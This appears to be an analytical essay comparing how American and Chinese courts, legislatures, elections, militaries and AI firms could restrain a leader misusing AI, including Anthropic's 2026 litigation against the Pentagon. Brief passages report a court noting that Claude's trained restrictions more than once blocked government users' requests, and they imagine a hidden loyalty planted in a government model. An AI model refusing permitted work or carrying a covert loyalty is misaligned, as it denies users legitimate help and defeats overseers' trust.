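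The World Justice Project, an American nonprofit that surveys households and legal experts, ranked the United States 26th of 142 countries for the rule of law in 2024 and China 95th. On a scale from 0 to 1, the United States scored about 0.7 and China just under 0.5. The United States slipped to 27th of 143 in 2025. The overall scores understate the difference in constraints on government power, where China ranks near the bottom, because they also include public order, where China does well.

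### Suing the American government

People often sue the US government, and courts often at least pause the policies they challenge. By May 2026 the administration faced more than 700 lawsuits over its policies, according to an Associated Press review published by Fortune (2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* summarises the same review, and its figures imply that courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration in about 250 cases.

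Suing the government has become riskier for some lawyers. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several large law firms, which he accused of abusing the legal system for partisan ends. The orders threatened the firms' access to government buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued and won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals with the White House, promising almost $1 billion of free legal work for causes it supported. Someone suing over the government's use of AI can still find a lawyer, but fewer of the biggest firms may want to take the case.

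Judges are under pressure as well. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, recorded more than 500 threats against them in the 2025 fiscal year. Trump called for the impeachment of a judge who had tried to stop deportation flights, and Chief Justice John Roberts publicly rebuked such calls. Conservative judges have also been in danger. In 2022 an armed man travelled to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's home planning to kill him. But federal judges serve for life and the president can't dismiss them, and 250 rulings suggest that fear has not stopped most of them from ruling against the government.

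### Whether officials obey

The AP found that judges had ruled that the administration violated court orders in at least 31 lawsuits during its first 15 months, or about one in eight of the cases in which courts had blocked it. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* gives examples in which officials sent scores of alleged gang members to a Salvadoran prison, withheld billions of dollars in foreign aid, and did not restore the programmes of Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster.

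Other counts differ because they measure different things. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* found 34 cases in which courts raised concerns about noncompliance, close to the AP's figure. *The Washington Post* found a much higher rate in July 2025, when, according to Truthout, it identified 165 cases with rulings against the administration and 57 in which somebody had accused it of defying or frustrating the courts. An accusation is easier to make than a finding, so the AP's one in eight is probably the better estimate of proven disobedience, though it would miss violations that nobody noticed.

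These counts mostly leave out habeas cases brought by people in immigration detention, which ask a judge to decide whether the government is holding them lawfully. The government's record in these cases is much worse. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) reports a total of 300 by early April. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey admitted that the government had violated dozens of orders in such cases since December 2025. Reason (2026) puts the number at 72. Some of these violations may reflect an overloaded bureaucracy, but a New Jersey judge, Zahid Quraishi, called the government's behaviour "intentional misconduct".

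The administration denies defying the courts. Its lawyers have argued about the meaning of orders, cited favourable rulings from higher courts, and said that judges had not prohibited the disputed actions. A White House spokeswoman told the AP that the administration would keep complying with "lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones.

There is a serious case that lower courts have overreached. A single unelected trial judge could until recently block a president's policy nationwide, and opponents could choose a court where they expected a friendly judge. Presidents of both parties have complained about this. Higher courts also sided with the White House in nearly half of the AP's 31 cases. However, the government normally has to obey an order until a higher court lifts it. If officials may decide for themselves whether an order is lawful, the order protects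 nobody during the appeal. Vice President JD Vance has suggested that the president could ignore court orders.

Judges have limited means of forcing the government to comply. They can fine officials or jail them for contempt, but they rely on marshals, who work for the executive branch, to carry out such orders. The president can also pardon criminal contempt. In Minnesota, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz tried calling senior officials to testify and publicising how many orders the government had violated, according to Just Security.

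Officials obey most court orders, but they may be less likely to obey orders about AI. Much of the disobedience concerns immigration, one of the president's highest priorities, and a president who was using AI to stay in power would care even more about winning a dispute over it.

### The Supreme Court and the president

The Supreme Court has strengthened the president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it held that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), it held that trial judges probably can't block a policy nationwide when an order protecting the people who sued would be enough. That year it also let the president dismiss members of independent agencies while their lawsuits over the dismissals continued.

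The Court has also ruled against Trump on important questions. In 2025 it stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelans under an 18th-century wartime law without giving them a proper chance to object. It also refused to let the president deploy the National Guard in Illinois while the case over that deployment continued. In February 2026 it struck down many of his tariffs because the emergency law he relied on didn't authorise them. The administration then imposed new tariffs under a different law.

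In these cases the Court gave the president more control over the executive branch, but it was more sceptical when he claimed power that Congress had not given him over people, states or taxes. If that pattern holds, a president could probably replace officials who objected to a surveillance system, but would have more trouble defending the system itself in court. People who sued over it might win protection only for themselves, although *CASA* left room for class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The threat of prosecution after leaving office would deter the president less than it did before 2024.

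### Courts under the party

The Chinese Communist Party rejects judicial independence in principle. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist "erroneous" Western ideas such as judicial independence and the separation of powers. The party oversees the courts through political-legal committees, which exist at each level of government and also supervise the police and prosecutors. A committee can decide the outcome of a sensitive case before the trial begins. Judges decide most ordinary cases, such as divorces and contract disputes, without instructions from a committee.

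A person with a complaint against China's leadership would struggle even to find a lawyer. The authorities can take away lawyers' licences. In a crackdown that began in July 2015, police questioned or detained about 300 rights lawyers and activists. One of them, Wang Quanzhang, had defended members of the banned Falun Gong movement, and a court later sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for subversion. In 2023 another court sentenced the legal scholar Xu Zhiyong to 14 years.

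No Chinese court is known to have overturned a decision by the party's central leadership, so no known case has tested whether the leadership would obey such a ruling. Chinese courts also acquit fewer than one criminal defendant in a thousand, but this is weaker evidence that they lack independence. Prosecutors drop some weak cases before trial, and American federal courts also acquit very few defendants, since most plead guilty.

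Chinese courts constrain local officials. Since 1990, citizens have been able to sue government agencies over matters such as fines, permits and land seizures. They bring hundreds of thousands of these suits a year and win a minority of them. Xi's reforms moved much of the control over local courts' budgets and appointments to the provinces, so a county government now has less power over the judges who hear cases against it. The suits help Beijing discover and discipline officials who ignore its policies.

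Courts have also limited how private organisations use AI. After a law lecturer sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to scan their faces, the courts ordered the park to delete his facial data. The rulings in favour of workers replaced by AI also restrained companies, and the government welcomed those rulings.

A Chinese court might stop a county police force from using AI cameras to extort money from shopkeepers, but it would not stop a national surveillance programme. The law on suing the government excludes national defence and foreign affairs, and it covers government agencies but not the party committees that instruct them.

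### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American courts have already heard one major dispute about the government's use of frontier AI. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

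Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for some agencies to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

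The government argued that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote a four-page memo justifying the label. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and complained that its leaders had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. Amodei had told the department before it acted that the company did not object to that use.

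Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the department applied the label under two laws. Challenges under those laws go to different courts, and Anthropic filed both on March 9.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on March 26, less than a month after Trump's order, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence undermined Michael's warning. Anthropic can't switch Claude off once it is running on military systems, because the company has no access to it there. And the day after the department made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

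The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the department had good grounds for excluding Claude. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

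The two laws also define the risk differently. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that the broader law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the broader law at deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

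| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal trial court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First decision | Blocked, March 26 | Left in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, October 13 |

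Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was expected. The Washington case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the second designation still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

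Anthropic did well on the first three steps. It had no trouble bringing its case, and former judges, retired officers and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs supporting it. A judge ruled against the president's order, and the government complied with her March injunction for more than five months. The California ruling also protected Anthropic from measures that, according to its unrebutted evidence, could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. But the company has so far lost on the second designation. If that ruling stands, the department will have a powerful threat to use against the next supplier that wants to set limits.

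A complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't stop the military from using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither court ruled on whether the military may use AI in these ways, and both sides agreed that the department could buy AI from another company. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Anthropic's limits were also only promises in a contract, and because the company can't see how the department uses Claude, it might never learn if the department broke them.

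Many people who distrust the administration might still agree with Hegseth that a private company shouldn't decide how an elected government uses its weapons. The usual alternative is for Congress to write the limits into law, and until it does, judges have little to enforce. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public, and a court that agreed could not forbid it.

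### What a Chinese company could do

A Chinese AI company that received a similar demand from the party would have far fewer options. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and courts would not hear a challenge to a decision about national defence. The demand might also come through the party committee inside the company, in which case there would be no government decision to challenge.

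The company could lobby quietly, look for a sympathetic ministry, or delay the work and do it badly, but public criticism would be dangerous. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Ant Group, the financial company he controlled. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Alibaba accepted the penalty and promised to comply, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. Alibaba may well have broken competition law, but it had little prospect of getting a court to consider whether the regulators were also punishing its founder's speech. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin considered whether the US government was punishing the company's speech and concluded that it was.

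Chinese companies have more success in court against the American government. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi sued the Pentagon for putting it on a list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. A judge in Washington blocked the designation within two months, and the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

### Slow courts and secret programmes

The American advantage in courts is large when the government acts openly. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media, so the company knew at once what to challenge. Even then, Anthropic waited 27 days for a temporary order and six months for a final ruling from the first court. A government could do a great deal with advanced AI in 27 days, and a court can't undo all of it. For example, officials ordered to delete a database could still remember which of their opponents it identified.

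People can't easily challenge a programme they don't know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends a case.

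The closest precedent is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. From 2006 a secret court approved the programme, normally after hearing only the government's side. The public learned the details in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked them. Two years later, an ordinary federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. American courts did eventually act, which is more than a Chinese court would have done, but by then the programme had run for over a decade. That is several times longer than the 12 to 24 months for which Anthropic hopes the United States can lead in AI.

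Some invented numbers show how much secrecy matters. If a challenge to an open policy has an 80% chance of getting past each of the four steps, it succeeds about 41% of the time. If secrecy cuts the chance that anybody can bring a case to 5%, the challenge succeeds less than 3% of the time, even though the judges are just as independent and the government is just as likely to obey them.

Even if a case about a secret AI system reached a judge, the judge would depend heavily on officials to describe the system honestly. American courts have traditionally presumed that officials act in good faith, but Just Security found 90 cases since January 2025 in which courts distrusted what the government had told them. In most of those cases, the other side could check the government's account against its own evidence. If the AI system was classified, the other side might not have any.

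## Whether rivals inside the system could check its leader

Judges can rule only on cases that somebody brings, and they depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. Other powerful people can act without a lawsuit. A legislator can demand documents, a governor can refuse to cooperate, a general can object to an order, and the head of an AI company can decline to supply a model. Whether they do so depends largely on elite competition, which is rivalry among people and institutions strong enough to block or replace a leader.

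### Where a rival's power comes from

Rivals restrain a leader best when they hold power that the leader did not give them and cannot take away. An American defence secretary commands far more people than a senator does, but the president can dismiss the secretary at any time and has no such power over the senator.

Formally independent politicians can still depend on the president. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman and a critic of President Trump, lost his 2026 primary to a challenger Trump backed, according to ABC News' *White House confronts Democrats over planned probes, claiming possible 'criminality'* (2026). Other Republicans had reason to fear the same. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that Congress mainly checks presidents when the other party controls it. That fits V-Dem's finding that congressional restraint on the president fell steeply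 in 2025, when Republicans held both chambers.

Rivals can check a leader in a dictatorship too. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of them, far more than popular uprisings had.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Trump's opponents took power from his party in the midterms on November 3, the first national test of whether they still could. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, with two races still undecided, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). No party has won a larger majority there since 1990. Democrats also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (ABC News,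 2026).

About 49% of eligible Americans voted in the 2026 midterms. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy calls this the highest midterm turnout since the 1940s (*The 2026 US Midterms*, 2026), while other estimates rank it second-highest in more than a century. About half of the voters cast their ballots before election day.

Kenworthy writes that the administration had tried to prevent early voting, block certain people from voting, prosecute election workers and have some of the election's results thrown out, including the Senate result in Alaska. Trump has long said that stopping fraud requires tighter rules. Courts ruled against the administration in all 30 cases Kenworthy counts, and Republican presidents had appointed many of the judges. Some people feared that federal officials would seize ballot boxes or voting machines, but this didn't happen. State governments run American elections,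 and several had signalled that they would counter any attempt to intimidate voters.

Republicans had also redrawn electoral districts in several states, and some Democratic states, including California, did the same. The new maps didn't save the Republican majority. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had aimed to win 11 of the state's 14 House seats, but within a week of the election Democrats looked likely to hold 10. The legislators had spread Republican voters across so many districts that when voters swung against the party, it lost seats it would otherwise have kept.

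Before the election, Trump said he would accept only "honest" results. On election night he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept them. He also said Democrats had done a good job and blamed Republican candidates for the losses, as PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job'* (2026) reports.

### Did the ordinary checks work?

Frances Lee, a political scientist, thinks they did. In September she predicted that the midterms would follow the usual pattern, that redistricting would not protect Republicans from a swing, and that most losing candidates would concede. In an interview after the election (Sides and Lee 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*), she said that if anything she had been too cautious. The president's party has lost seats in all but two midterms since 1938, and this time Republicans lost about as many as past elections would suggest for a president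 with approval below 40%. Her argument deserves extra weight because she made it before the vote, when the result could have proved her wrong.

Langfitt (2026), in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, found other political scientists who agreed. The liberal Center for American Progress argues in *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* that the result also improved the chances of a free and fair election in 2028.

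The law professor Chika Okafor is less reassured, arguing that American democracy "still remains in the red" despite the Democratic victory (Okafor (2026), *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America’s Democracy*). Kenworthy calls the election a success but still worries about wealthy donors, partisan redistricting and unequal representation, problems that began long before Trump took office.

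The size of the Democratic victory makes the evidence harder to interpret. The party won the national vote by its largest margin since the 1970s, so nobody could have changed control of the House by disputing a few districts. Lee herself said that very close races would be a tougher test of whether losers concede. A close presidential election in 2028 would be tougher still, because the loser would give up control of the executive branch.

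The election shows that voters can still give the president's opponents control of Congress, but not that Congress would restrain a president whose own party controlled it, as Trump's has since January 2025. The new members take their seats on January 3, 2027, almost two years into Trump's term. If someone had gained a decisive lead in AI during those two years, this check would have come too late.

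### Threats of impeachment and threats of prosecution

Trump accepted the result but objected to what Democrats planned to do with it. Some Democrats talked about impeaching Attorney General Todd Blanche, and Representative Robert Garcia, who will probably chair the House Oversight Committee, advised Trump officials to "lawyer up". On November 7 Trump announced that he was ordering the Justice Department to investigate Democrats over alleged threats against members of his administration (Cirrone, 2026, *Trump orders DOJ probe into Democrats over alleged threats against admin officials*). He called the Democrats extortionists and said they should go to prison.

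Executive Watch, a project critical of Trump, argues in its commentary *Trump Orders the DOJ to Investigate Democrats Performing Their Job* (2026) that treating impeachment as extortion is farcical because the Constitution provides for impeachment. Politico found that Trump had misrepresented what the Democrats said. For example, Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked donors to the new White House ballroom for records and warned them of subpoenas, not prison.

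The White House made a narrower argument two days later. Its counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to Garcia that threats meant to deter people from public service, or legal demands made only to abuse or frighten them, "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Members of Congress can break the law by threatening people, but the Constitution protects them from prosecution for their official acts in Congress, so a case based on an impeachment vote or a committee subpoena would probably fail. Blanche first said there "could be" a crime to investigate, then said that Congress has oversight authority and that his department would keep working with it.

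The order doesn't seem to have frightened Democrats into dropping their plans. On November 24, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) was still collecting announcements of new inquiries, including some into AI companies, government surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Trump can't fire lawmakers, so they can ignore a threat more easily than officials can. But an inquiry could scare off witnesses and donors who lack lawmakers' legal protection.

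### What the new Congress can do about AI

Congress's most useful power over AI in 2027 will probably be demanding information. Democrats will chair every committee and can issue subpoenas without Republican votes. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The companies were free to ignore those letters, but from January committees can compel them to answer.

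Congress can question companies more easily than it can question the executive branch. If an official defies a subpoena, the House can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the president's attorney general runs that department. The House can also sue, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, who had been Trump's White House counsel, in 2019, and he did not testify until 2021. An AI company has more to lose from a public fight and can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice secret. So a committee that suspected the Pentagon of misusing a model might learn more from the company that supplied it.

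This also helps the engineer who finds a secret loyalty in a government model. The engineer could lawfully take classified evidence to the congressional intelligence committees, which the president's opponents will now run. Those opponents would be more likely to act on the evidence than the president's allies would have been, although they might also be too quick to believe weak accusations.

Passing laws will be harder. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes it, they need two-thirds of both chambers, which means about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises military spending. Trump could veto those too, but that would be politically riskier. In his first term, Congress overrode only one veto, his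 veto of a defence bill.

The bills that Democrats described after the election would do little to stop a president from abusing AI, even if they pass. They cover the electricity costs of data centres, independent testing of advanced models, and companies' liability for harm. Independent testers might discover a hidden loyalty in a model, but none of these proposals directly limits how the government may use AI against its own citizens. Amodei's proposed restrictions on surveillance would need a separate law.

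The president can do a lot alone. He commands the military and the intelligence agencies, and can tell them to use AI they have already bought. He can dismiss officials who object, choose suppliers with fewer scruples, pardon people convicted of federal crimes, and decide through the Commerce Department which chips American firms may export. Suppose he ordered an agency to rank citizens by political loyalty. Congress could expose the programme within weeks if a supplier revealed it, and could refuse to fund it in the next budget. But the agency could keep running it until the money ran out, and a budget dispute might shut down much of the government.

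Congress could also try to remove him. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become its speaker, has not ruled it out. The Senate has never convicted a president. Conviction takes 67 votes if everyone is present, so Democrats would again need 11 Republicans.

Anthropic says the United States could lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months in 2028. An opposition Congress will sit for most or all of that year, until January 2029. This makes American leadership safer than it looked in 2025, even though nobody has yet changed the laws on what a president may do with AI.

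### States and the army

American states hold power independently of the president. Voters choose their governors and legislatures. States employ their own police and prosecutors, and a president can't pardon anyone for a state crime. Because states run elections, a president who wanted to rig one would have to defeat or win over officials in many places at once.

State politicians sometimes resist a president of their own party. Trump pressed Indiana to redraw its U.S. House districts, but in December 2025 the state's heavily Republican senate voted 31 to 19 against it. States can also withhold data. In 2025 the Justice Department began suing states for their full voter lists, which it said it needed to check that states were keeping them accurate. Such lists would be very useful to an AI system built to profile voters.

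States are much weaker against a secret federal programme. They have no say over what the National Security Agency runs in its own data centres, they depend heavily on federal money, and none has AI to match the federal government's. State governments can also contribute to democratic decline, as the redrawn districts show.

The American military is a different kind of check, because a democracy doesn't want generals to have political power. Soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse plainly unlawful orders, but otherwise they obey the president. In June 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using active-duty troops against protesters, and Trump did not send them in under the Insurrection Act, which would have allowed it. Trump fired Esper that November. In February 2025 he also dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the country's highest-ranking officer. Presidents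 may lawfully do this, and supporters see it as civilian control of the military. But it means an officer who objects can delay a president only until the president finds a replacement.

### AI companies as rivals or allies of the president

Leading AI companies have money, expertise and technology that the government wants, and the president doesn't appoint their chief executives. Anthropic used this independence when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. But one company's refusal doesn't stop the government if another company will supply a similar model. If three companies could do the job and each independently had a 60% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only about 22% of the time. So although competition among AI companies makes it harder for one of them to dominate the country, it also helps a president find a willing supplier.

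A company can also decide that it gains more from friendship with the president. Nvidia, whose chips are central to the American lead in compute, shows how close that friendship can become. In November 2026, Jensen Huang was out as its chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and the board rejected his offer to return. *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him a few days later, on November 23, apparently at Trump's request. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (PBS News, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress*, 2026).

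*Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials spent the weekend planning Huang's return and offered the company assurances. They told CBS News that Trump was worried about the economy. But Nvidia had also given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom (Occhino (2026), *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*), and *The New York Times* found a dozen ties between the company and the president's family (Stanciuc (2026), *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*). These connections don't prove that anyone traded favours. The episode does show that a president can influence who runs the most important company in the AI supply chain without a law or a vote. Nvidia's board also had good reason to listen, because the company needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in China.

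Members of both parties objected. Republican senator John Curtis asked who in the government had weighed in and what they had told the board. Three Republican committee chairmen said the reinstatement did not resolve the national security questions. On December 1, members of the outgoing Congress questioned Huang for 12 hours, and he told them he did not believe the woman was a spy (Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026)). Republicans may find it easier to defy Trump now that he is unpopular and their party has just lost the midterms. If so, the election strengthened this check before the new members took office.

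The government may soon own part of the AI companies as well. It already has stakes in Intel and IBM, and in June Trump planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI firms, although there was no legal mechanism for doing so (Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In October he said the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The idea also has support on the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half. A serious argument for public ownership is that it could spread the wealth from AI. But if the president controlled the shares, he would gain a say in companies that might otherwise refuse him. An independent fund with no vote on company decisions would avoid much of that danger.

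Alliances between presidents and technology companies can also break down. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then fell out with him in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Both backed down because each had something the other needed. An AI company would be less able to check a president who had gained control of its best model and no longer needed the people who made it.

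### How Xi escaped the limits on his power

China once had some limits on how long a leader could stay in power. After Mao Zedong's long rule, the party leadership under Deng Xiaoping limited the presidency to two five-year terms in the 1982 constitution. The more powerful post of party general secretary never had a fixed limit, but Hu Jintao gave it up in 2012 after ten years. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidential limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi began a third term as party leader in October 2022 and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, with allies. He did not name a successor.

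No other Chinese politician now has a source of power that clearly lies outside Xi's reach:

| Possible rival | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Voters elect them; the president can't dismiss them | The party controls who may stand; the legislature can remove members the party accuses |
| Regional leaders | Voters elect governors | The central party appoints and moves provincial leaders |
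| Senior officers | The president picks and can dismiss them; the Senate confirms them | Xi chairs the commission that promotes and dismisses them |
| Heads of AI companies | Owners and boards choose them, sometimes under government pressure | Owners and boards choose them, under the party's authority |

### The purges of 2025 and 2026

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces and had seven members in 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, along with eight other senior officers. In January 2026 the authorities began investigating the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and General Liu Zhenli. Both lost their seats on the state commission in August, according to The News International's *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (2026). The party expelled another 33 people on October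 29, and only two of the seven seats are now filled, one of them by Xi (Mann (2026), *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*).

The purges go well beyond the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022, according to Li (2026), *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, an article in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the CCP. Officers with temporary or unconfirmed appointments seem to fill many of the empty posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In June, two civilians, a former party chief of Xinjiang and a senior financial regulator, lost their seats in the legislature along with six generals (Zhang (2026), *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid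 ongoing anti-corruption drive*).

Corruption in the Chinese military is real, and some of these officers probably took bribes, but the charges also concern loyalty. *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Beijing accused two top generals of both disloyalty and corruption when it removed them in September. After the investigation of Zhang Youxia began, the army's newspaper accused him of undermining the rule that gives the commission's chairman the final say.

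Zhang was the closest thing Xi had to an independent rival in the military. He was one of the few serving generals with combat experience, his father had fought alongside Xi's, and Xi had kept him on past the usual retirement age. In 2025 rumours spread abroad that Zhang was taking power from Xi, but his fall suggests that he didn't have enough power to protect even himself.

### Chinese AI companies under the party

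Chinese AI companies are valuable to the party but have little power to bargain with it. Large private companies have party committees. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Americans who support government stakes in AI companies might want to make sure those stakes don't give the government similar influence.

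Xi also needs these companies, especially while American export controls make Chinese progress harder. In February 2025 he invited leading entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Jack Ma, who had largely disappeared from public life after angering the party by criticising regulators. The party may treat talented engineers better because it needs them, but it decides when to do so, and Ma's return depended on Xi's approval.

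### Do factions restrain Xi?

China's leaders have sometimes faced real rivals. In the 1980s, party elders such as Deng Xiaoping forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. The elders could do this because they had prestige and army ties from the revolution that neither general secretary could take away. Today's retired leaders have no comparable power.

In his work on dictatorships, Svolik argues that allies can restrain a dictator while they can credibly threaten to remove him. A dictator who gains power in small steps, without provoking them to act, can eventually become too strong for them to remove. Xi seems to have passed that point. He had himself promoted many of the officers he has purged since 2023, including He Weidong, so the purges look more like a leader replacing subordinates he no longer trusts than a struggle between rival camps.

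The same purges could also be a sign of weakness. A secure leader shouldn't need to remove so many of his own appointees, and generals who expect to be next have a motive to conspire. The party also hides its disagreements, so colleagues may talk Xi out of some decisions without outsiders learning about it. But the possibility of a plot is a poor safeguard against the misuse of AI, and fear of one could push Xi towards AI systems that watch his generals or replace some of them.

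The safest way for ambitious officials to rise is to help Xi against the others. Wright (2026) reports in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* that General Zhang Shengmin, who led the purges and is the only member besides Xi left on the military commission, has now joined the Politburo. This competition gives nobody a reason to report Xi, but it does restrain the officials below him. A minister who secretly built an AI system for his own use would have many colleagues eager to report him.

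The next scheduled test is the party congress due in the autumn of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Delegates will formally choose a new Central Committee, which will choose the Politburo and the general secretary, but senior leaders settle the important names beforehand. A successor with supporters of his own would be the clearest sign that somebody other than Xi still has influence. If Xi takes a fourth term without such a successor, the next test would normally come at the 2032 congress, when he will be 79.

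## How often democratic decline is reversed, and how one-party rule changes

A leader who misuses AI might get away with it for years, so it matters whether people could remove that leader later. Reversibility is the chance that people inside a system can eventually get rid of a bad government or policy. American voters took Congress from the president's party in November 2026, but a full democratic recovery would take longer. Other countries' experience gives some idea of how likely that recovery is.

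### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses V-Dem's data from 1900 to 2022 to find countries whose democracy declined and then recovered. It defines a decline as a loss of at least 0.10 on the Electoral Democracy Index, about as much as the United States lost in 2025. It defines a recovery as a gain of at least 0.10 that starts within five years of the end of the decline.

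By this definition, 98 of 204 completed declines (48%) ended in recovery. Nord (2025) later counted 102 recoveries from 198 declines through 2023, or 52%. On average, a country's score fell for about three years, stayed low for more than two, and rose for almost four, about nine years in total. In 93% of recoveries, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level.

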